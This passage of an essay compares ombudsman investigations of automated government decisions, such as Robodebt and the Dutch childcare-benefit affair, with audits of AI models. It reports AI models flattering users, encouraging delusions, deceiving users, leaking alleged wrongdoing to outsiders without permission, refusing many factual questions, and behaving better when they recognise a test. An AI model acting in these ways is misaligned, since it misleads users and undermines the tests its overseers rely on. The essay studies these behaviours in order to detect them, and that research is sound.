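The department did not appeal the decision, and one of its lawyers found no legal error in it. But the department followed the ruling only in that case and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions like this one, so other claimants could not cite it, and the ombudsman seems not to have known about it. After a similar decision in May 2018, the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal that would have made the legal problem public.

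Carney's tribunal, which relied on complaints, was very good at finding the flaw. A member with one person's papers and the text of the Act could see that the evidence did not prove the debt. But the tribunal did almost nothing to correct the flaw in other cases. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), Carney says that it dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts.

The scheme ended because a few people went on to the Federal Court, where the department could not quietly limit a ruling to one case. With help from Victoria Legal Aid, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato each challenged their debts in 2019. The department withdrew Masterton's debt after she sued. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared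 her debt invalid.

The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people.

Seven months before the concession in Amato's case, the ombudsman published a follow-up to Glenn's report. The department had agreed to all eight recommendations, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found that it had made "significant progress" on them. The letters were clearer, but many of the debts they described were still unlawful, so the acceptance rate was a poor measure of the investigation's success.

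Neither approach worked well. The ombudsman had the access and staff to assess the whole scheme, but he did not check the debts or their legal basis. The tribunal did examine the legal basis, but it could not apply its ruling to anyone else's debt. If the tribunal had published Carney's decision, or if the ombudsman's staff had searched for rulings on averaging, one person's appeal might have led the office to the flaw in time for the 2017 report.

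### Changes after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the law require departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the ombudsman. It also recommended keeping a log of the ombudsman's communications with a department during an own-initiative investigation, and publishing significant tribunal decisions. It said the government should make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and consider creating a body to audit those decisions.

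The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a later bill to strengthen the ombudsman's powers and create the duty to assist. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman.

A duty to assist should make concealment riskier, and a log would make it harder for a department to negotiate privately over a report. Glenn's office could already have sought legal advice or recalculated a sample of debts in 2017, but neither measure would have made it do so.

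### Cancelled payments and an outdated system

The same office soon found another automated system that did not follow the law. Australia had changed its rules so that, from April 2022, officials had to be able to consider the circumstances of jobseekers who failed to meet certain requirements before cancelling their benefits. The system continued to cancel payments automatically.

On 6 August 2025 the ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's summary, *Automation* (2025), the ombudsman recommended that agencies keep their automated systems in line with law and policy, and keep testing whether the resulting decisions are lawful, fair and reasonable.

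This time the ombudsman clearly identified the legal fault and could say exactly how many people it had affected. Kelly could not do that for disability benefits in Northern Ireland, where the fault lay in many separate judgements by assessors. If a system makes the same mistake under the same conditions, investigators who know those conditions can search its records for every affected case.

Complaints were unlikely to reveal this fault. A jobseeker whose payment stopped might well complain, but the letter could look correct to someone who knew they had missed a requirement and did not know that the law now allowed an official to consider why. An adviser who knew about the change in the law might have spotted the problem from one client's case.

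An investigator could have found the problem without any cases, by asking the department in April 2022 how it had changed the system to match the new law. This would have taken one letter and perhaps a demonstration of the software, and the Australian office had the power to ask. The office reported a year after the cancellations had ended, so its investigation established what had gone wrong but came too late to protect the people affected.

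### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In the Netherlands, the ombudsman found serious wrongdoing early, but the harm continued. The tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2014 one of its anti-fraud teams suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped payments to parents who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

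Parents complained to the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen. In August 2017 he reported on 232 families and concluded that the authority had been disproportionately harsh with them. Some had gone without the money while waiting a very long time for an answer to their objections. He recommended that the authority compensate them.

The complaints had led him to the right problem, but he could not order compensation, and the government did not agree to pay it until late 2019. His investigation also covered only the customers of one agency, though the authority had treated parents elsewhere in similar ways. Tens of thousands of families turned out to have suffered, and some had to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake or a missing payment. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

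The courts had made this harder to stop, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that a parent who had failed to pay part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. An ombudsman who objected to that rule in 2017 would have been criticising officials for applying the law as judges then understood it. In Australia, by contrast, the law supported the claimants from the start.

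Automation played a less direct part than in Robodebt, because officials made the decision to stop the payments in Eindhoven. But the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory.

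The 232 families could describe how officials had treated them, but nobody could have detected this unfairness from a single case, as in the hypothetical example of the hardship grants. If the ombudsman had widened the Eindhoven investigation to ask how the authority chose whom to check, he might have found the model three years earlier. The complaints gave him good reason to ask, even though none of the complainants could have known the answer.

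### The European Ombudsman's questions about AI

The ombudsmen in Australia and the Netherlands examined systems that had already done harm. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, tried to start sooner. In March 2024 she asked the European Commission how it decided whether to use artificial intelligence and how it would supervise the results. She called this a "strategic initiative", a procedure the office uses to gather information without alleging maladministration.

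The European Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission decides on and uses artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on three planned tools. The first would summarise the public's comments on proposed laws, including whether people seemed to support them. The second would help staff search the enormous files in competition cases. The third would find sources and draft replies to complaints that a national government had broken EU law.

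She worried that organised groups might manipulate the first tool to make a policy look more popular than it was, and that errors or bias in the second could affect an investigation of a company. With the third, she worried that staff might trust the tool's suggestions too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, and so repeat a past mistake in many new replies.

The Commission answered in writing in July, and its staff met the ombudsman's team in September. All three tools were still in development or procurement, so the team had no decisions to sample. O'Reilly closed the initiative in December without finding fault. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* (2024) records the Commission's assurance that its tools would support human decision-makers, not replace them.

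She was not fully satisfied with this assurance. If staff checked a tool by repeating all of its reasoning, they would lose the time it was meant to save, so in practice they would check less. She therefore wanted the Commission to train staff to question the results, and to state in its procedures that it encouraged them to depart from a tool's suggestions. She also suggested a public register of AI systems, and asked the Commission to consider assessing the effect on people's rights before using AI in decisions that affect the public, even where the law did not require an assessment.

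It is too early to say whether this prevented any errors. Her advice was sensible, and a department can change a tool much more cheaply before it starts relying on it. But she examined the Commission's plans and promises, and an ombudsman who asked Australian officials about their plans in 2015 might also have received a reassuring answer. At this stage, it may be most useful to settle whether a system will record its suggestions and the officials' final decisions. Without those records, no later investigator could measure how often staff accepted a wrong suggestion.

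The initiative also covered only the tools that the Commission had told the public about. According to CADE's *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into AI use in EU funding evaluations*, a Polish company later complained that outside experts had used AI tools to assess bids for an EU fund for innovative businesses, after its own bid failed. It had applied by a November 2023 deadline, four months before O'Reilly opened her initiative, so experts may already have been using such tools while her office was asking about systems the Commission had yet to finish.

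O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, found no grounds to reopen the company's case, but she opened a wider inquiry into whether applicants are told when evaluators use AI, how AI influences the experts' judgement, and whether its use could expose confidential business information to outside companies. Another complaint, from a civil society organisation, led her to examine how the Commission oversees the drafting of technical standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's annual report for 2025.

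The Polish complaint drew attention to a use of AI that an inquiry into official projects could easily miss, since an expert can paste a bid into a commercial chatbot without the Commission approving a system. Most applicants would be unlikely to notice, because they see comments and a score, and a comment written with AI may look much like any other.

The inquiry's stated aim is to determine whether the existing rules and safeguards are good enough. Finding out whether AI had changed who received the money would require a different test. For example, investigators could ask new experts to score a random sample of the bids without AI, then compare the results with the original scores.

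## Finding systematic flaws in the judgment of AI models

Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule, but a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such rule that people can read. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, then train them further to produce answers that score well. The result is more like an official's judgment than a formula. If someone asks whether they were wrong to miss their sister's wedding, nobody can look up how the model will answer. People have to examine the model's answers to find a systematic flaw.

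People looking for systematic flaws in an AI model's judgment can start from user feedback, such as ratings, reports and complaints, much as an ombudsman starts from complaints. Or they can run a model audit, which is a planned test across many constructed or sampled cases. Like an own-initiative investigation, an audit begins without a user's complaint.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is hard to detect through user feedback because users may be pleased with a flattering answer.

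### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea a user put forward, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

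OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) traces the problem partly to user ratings. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

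OpenAI also used ratings to decide whether the update was ready, by giving it to a small number of users before the release and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had trained it partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a test that counted thumbs-ups was likely to favour it whether or not its advice was good.

OpenAI's planned tests missed the flaw too. They covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

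The best warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

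The testers' unease was a lead, like the tips that the Danish ombudsman gets from tax lawyers. OpenAI could have followed it up by writing a few hundred prompts in which users described bad plans and counting how often each version of the model approved of them. It could then have weighed those counts against the ratings.

Widespread public reports from users eventually exposed the flaw, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. The public reports may have worked better than the ratings because people have no reason to enjoy flattery meant for somebody else. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the answers with those of the week before, just as the Toronto flat owner could compare his tax assessment with the price he had paid. Fewer people would probably have noticed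 if the model had become more flattering gradually over a year.

### Whether people prefer answers that take their side

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities tested how common sycophancy is in AI models and whether people like it (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the 11 AI models tested cleared them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

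That figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because a model that guessed at random would clear about half of the authors. To tell flattery from poor judgment, the researchers would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom readers had cleared.

Their second set of questions, 3,027 general requests for advice, is better evidence. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of the answers that took a clear position. The models' average rate was much higher, apparently by 47 percentage points. The human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, so they indicate how people commonly give advice but don't establish how much approval is right.

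The team then tested how such answers affect people. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, as the person whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read an answer that either took their side or agreed with those readers. One of these experiments also varied how friendly the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

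In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of AI responses that took the participant's side.

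| Question | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying source (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| How willing are you to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| How likely are you to ask again about a similar problem? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

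The live conversation is closest to ordinary use, and its effects are smaller but still clear. Participants who were told they were right became more certain of it and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated the model about half a point higher out of seven. Even a small preference can matter a lot if a developer trains a model on ratings, because training favours whatever scores higher.

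The main weakness is that the researchers compared approval only with disapproval and did not include a balanced answer, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval. People may simply dislike condemnation, and might have rated a tactful, even-handed answer as highly as a flattering one. In the live experiment, some participants may also have been in the right, in which case the approving model gave them good advice. But the result is more relevant to user feedback because the researchers fixed each version's verdict before the participant described the conflict, and participants still rated the approving version higher.

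Many participants did not recognise the bias and called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair". Cheng and colleagues found that such comments were about equally common in both groups. People who believe they have received impartial advice have no reason to complain, much like the Northern Irish claimants who were told that Capita had contacted their doctors.

### Changing one fact at a time

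An auditor can test for sycophancy without relying on user satisfaction by giving the model two prompts that differ in a single fact. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about a deposit. The auditor writes two copies of a neutral account of the dispute, one beginning "I am the tenant" and the other "I am the landlord", and both asking "Am I in the right?" If the model tells both that they are right, the auditor can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

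An erratic model would also contradict itself sometimes. But if it made mistakes equally often in both directions, it would tell both people they were wrong about as often as it told both they were right. The sign of sycophancy is that the model tells both people they are right more often than it tells both they are wrong. This comparison avoids the difficulty with the 51 per cent figure.

The same method works for flaws that cannot be seen in any single answer. In the invented example of the hardship grants, an investigator had to find applicants from two groups whose circumstances were equally bad, which is hard with real people. An auditor testing a model can write one application and change only the applicant's group. But the changed fact must be one that should not affect the answer. A model may reasonably answer a question about a drug differently, for example, if the user mentions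 being a doctor.

The auditor can also put the same case to a model a thousand times, in separate conversations, which no ombudsman could do with an official. A model's answers usually vary, so repeating the case shows how often the model gets it wrong. But a thousand answers about one disputed deposit reveal little about how the model judges disputes over money in general.

The arithmetic shows why auditors need many different cases. Let *m* be the number of cases and *k* the number of times the auditor runs each pair. Suppose the effect of the changed fact varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each answer is an unpredictable yes or no. The margin of error for the average effect, at a 95 per cent level of confidence, is then:

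1.96 × √(0.2² ÷ *m* + 0.5 ÷ *mk*)

An auditor who runs one case 1,000 times gets a margin of error of about 39 percentage points. Running 200 cases five times each produces the same number of answers but reduces the margin to about 5 points. The choice of cases still matters, as it does in an ombudsman's file sample, because the auditor would learn no more about how the model judges family arguments from 200 disputes about deposits than from one.

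### Automated conversations

Some flaws emerge only after several exchanges, and writing thousands of long conversations by hand would take far too much work. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a free tool that uses AI to hold the conversations and score them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a model will endorse a bad idea if the user claims to be an expert.
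2. The researcher describes a suitable scenario in ordinary language.
3. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and simulates any files or software that the scenario needs. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
4. Another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and encouragement of delusions.
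5. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and revises the scenario.

Anthropic tested 14 models from several companies on 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 performed best overall, with roughly equal results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic considered concerning.

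Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models reported the wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. By changing one feature of a scenario at a time, Anthropic found that models did this less often if the organisation's leaders seemed uninvolved, or if the model was working as an assistant reporting to a human user.

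The researchers then made the supposed wrongdoing harmless. In one version, the company was pouring clean water into the ocean and the documents said this was safe, but employees wrote about keeping it "under wraps". Models still sometimes tried to report it. They seemed to be reacting partly to the form of the story, since a secret memo in a story usually means someone has done something wrong. A person who saw a model report real pollution might think it had judged well, and would need the clean-water version to learn that it would have reacted to almost any secret.

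Auditors using Petri still need good leads. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but better at varying the ones people gave them. If nobody had thought of sycophancy, an auditor using Petri could have missed it as easily as OpenAI's tests did.

### Two companies test each other's models

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to be lenient, as the US veterans' board did when it reviewed its own decisions. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by running their internal tests on each other's released models. Both companies turned off some safety filters outside the models for these tests.

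Anthropic's researchers mostly used simulated conversations like Petri's, some of them 80 turns long. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. That included GPT-4o, about two months after OpenAI had withdrawn the unusually flattering April update following a public outcry. The withdrawal had apparently not removed the underlying tendency. However, the researchers tested the version for software developers, which may behave differently from the one in ChatGPT.

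They also found a more dangerous form of sycophancy. When a simulated user described what seemed to be delusions, a model typically expressed doubt at first and suggested getting help. If the user ignored this for a few turns, the model often became encouraging, so a test that covered only the first answer would have missed the problem.

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this, but even o3 did it. In one conversation, a simulated cancer patient suspected a doctor of poisoning them, then described a conspiracy involving several murders and organised crime. The instructions encouraged o3 to emphasise empathy, and it never expressed suitable doubt about the story or suggested that the patient might need psychiatric help.

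OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, and still made many mistakes when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. User feedback would probably give a distorted picture of this trade-off, because users notice a refusal but may not recognise a false answer if they don't already know the correct one.

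Testing a competitor's model has its own difficulties. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and OpenAI's models sometimes failed to use them correctly. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed attacks that people had devised against particular models, so a different model could do well because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, which could lead them to soften their criticism, as can happen when an ombudsman shares a draft report.

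### Reading real conversations

The nearest equivalent to an ombudsman's file sample is a random sample of conversations that people have had with a model. These conversations are often very private, so researchers need a way to study them without reading what individual people wrote.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe false things, leave moral judgments to the model, or act against their own values. One Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarised the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without revealing who had written what.

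About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Someone reading conversations at random would need to read about 4,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The most common cause was sycophancy. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

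The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software was the most common subject, so an auditor who tested only typical uses would mostly test the safest ones. Sampling the riskier subjects more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling would be more efficient, as in the earlier example of benefit decisions on mental illness.

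Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This evidence from ordinary use supports the main finding of Cheng's experiments, but people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the researchers could not rule out other explanations for the higher ratings.

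Timing may explain part of this. People usually complain to an ombudsman after something has gone wrong, but they can click a thumbs-up before they act on the advice. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them, then returned to say they regretted sending them. One wrote, "it wasn't me". Others presumably felt the same and never mentioned it, so a developer could learn more by asking people again a week later.

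The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have become worse, or different people may have started giving feedback. Ombudsmen have the same trouble interpreting an increase in complaints.

### When a model recognises a test

Officials may take more care if they know an ombudsman is watching, which is one reason investigators value documents written before an inquiry began. An AI model can recognise a test from the prompt alone, and if it then answers more cautiously, the audit will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

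The first version of Petri contained many clues that a model was being tested. Some messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later material might recognise as false. Anthropic found that the simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did and asked almost six times as many questions per message. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two strongest models in the pilot, was known to recognise tests, so Anthropic warned that its scores in the more extreme scenarios were probably a little too favourable.

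Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tried to make the tests more realistic by rewriting the scenarios and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47 per cent in how often Claude models stated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. The drop was 22 per cent with the new scenarios alone and 37 per cent with the filter alone.

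About half of the problem therefore remained, counting only the cases where a model stated its suspicion. Anthropic expects the changes to help with unstated recognition too, but did not have firm evidence of how much. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by putting them later in the conversation, among routine material. Some models then missed them altogether, which an auditor could mistake for good behaviour.

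Past conversations avoid most of these problems, because the people in them were really asking for help. An auditor could use these conversations to check the simulated tests. If a model encouraged delusions in 1 per cent of realistic tests but in 5 per cent of comparable real conversations, the tests would be understating how often it does so.

### Whether the cases and the graders are reliable

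An auditor's scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask. Anthropic says that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could bring out a particular behaviour. A score of 0.2 for sycophancy, for example, does not mean that a fifth of real users receive sycophantic answers. Similarly, NIPSO's sample consisted mostly of appealed claims, so it could not show how common the fault was among all claimants. Petri's scores can still help compare models tested on the same scenarios.

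The scores also depend on the judge, which is usually another AI model. When Anthropic compared five judges, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for bad behavior than the other judges did. The scores from Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched more closely than those from any other pair. This could mean that both were accurate, or that they had learned the same mistakes from similar training. In early experiments, a single judge's scores also varied when it scored the same conversation twice, with a typical correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

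Using several judges reduces random disagreement, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them make. If they all regard lavish praise as kindness, none of them will report sycophancy. People need to check some of the conversations independently, preferably including both high and low scores. Such checks proved useful when OpenAI tested Claude's resistance to attempts to get around its safety training. In one test, Claude matched o3 only after the researchers allowed for the automated grader's errors.

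The study of 1.5 million conversations used Claude to rate Claude's behaviour. On a set of test conversations, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as within one level. Severe distortion is so rare that wrongly marking 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe could account for the entire figure. The grader can also miss real cases, and the initial filter removed about a tenth of the conversations with at least a moderate sign of trouble. The descriptions of what went wrong are therefore more reliable than the exact rate.

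### Access and repeated checks

An ombudsman can usually demand an authority's records, but an outside auditor of an AI model often has to work with whatever the developer provides. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that needed the models' private reasoning. The study of real Claude conversations depended on records held by Anthropic, where two of its four authors worked. A critic without such records can show that a model sometimes gives a bad answer, but will struggle to show how many people have received one.

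Outside groups can at least run simulated tests with Petri, which is freely available. Meridian Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute develop a version that includes more than 170 scenarios (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). Developers may train their models to do well on public scenarios, so auditors should keep some scenarios secret.

Models are easier to recheck than authorities. An ombudsman might need months to find out whether prison staff have really changed how they record segregation, while an auditor can run the same scenarios on a new model within hours and compare the results. In Anthropic's January 2026 tests with the larger set of scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors.

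The disadvantage is that findings go out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and any of them could have introduced a flaw that an earlier audit had ruled out. Audits therefore need repeating after each update, including small ones, since OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

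### Which approach suits which flaw

The table shows which approach seems more likely to find each kind of flaw first. The entries on sycophancy and delusions are based on the studies above, while several others are inferences from what a user can see.

| Flaw | Approach more likely to find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in how the model answers everyone | User feedback | Regular users can compare it with the previous version |
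| A mistake that users can easily check, such as a link that does not work | User feedback | Users notice and have a reason to report it |
| A failure in an unusual task that no auditor has thought of | User feedback | Millions of people try things that are not in any test |
| Long-standing sycophancy | Model audit, with paired prompts | Many users like the answers and think them fair |
| Different treatment of similar people | Model audit, with paired prompts | Each user sees only their own answer |
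| Growing encouragement of a delusion | Model audit, with long simulated conversations and samples of real ones | The person affected may see the encouragement as confirmation |
| False answers to difficult questions | Model audit, with questions whose answers are known | Users often ask because they do not know the answer |
| Good behaviour only during tests | Model audit, with samples of real conversations | Simulated tests would hide the flaw |
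| Advice that turns out badly months later | Neither reliably | Ratings come too early, and the conversation may not record the outcome |

The third row shows an important limit of audits. OpenAI concluded from the April episode that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Developers can learn more from that use by treating a complaint as the start of a wider investigation. If a user reports that a model praised her plan to stop taking prescribed medication, the developer could test the model on versions of the conversation with other drugs and with users who sound more or less confident, then search a sample of real conversations for similar advice.

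A developer would also need to read complaints instead of counting them. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same dangerous advice, 900 give it a thumbs-up, 99 do not respond and one writes that it nearly killed her. Training on the ratings alone would make the model more likely to repeat the advice.
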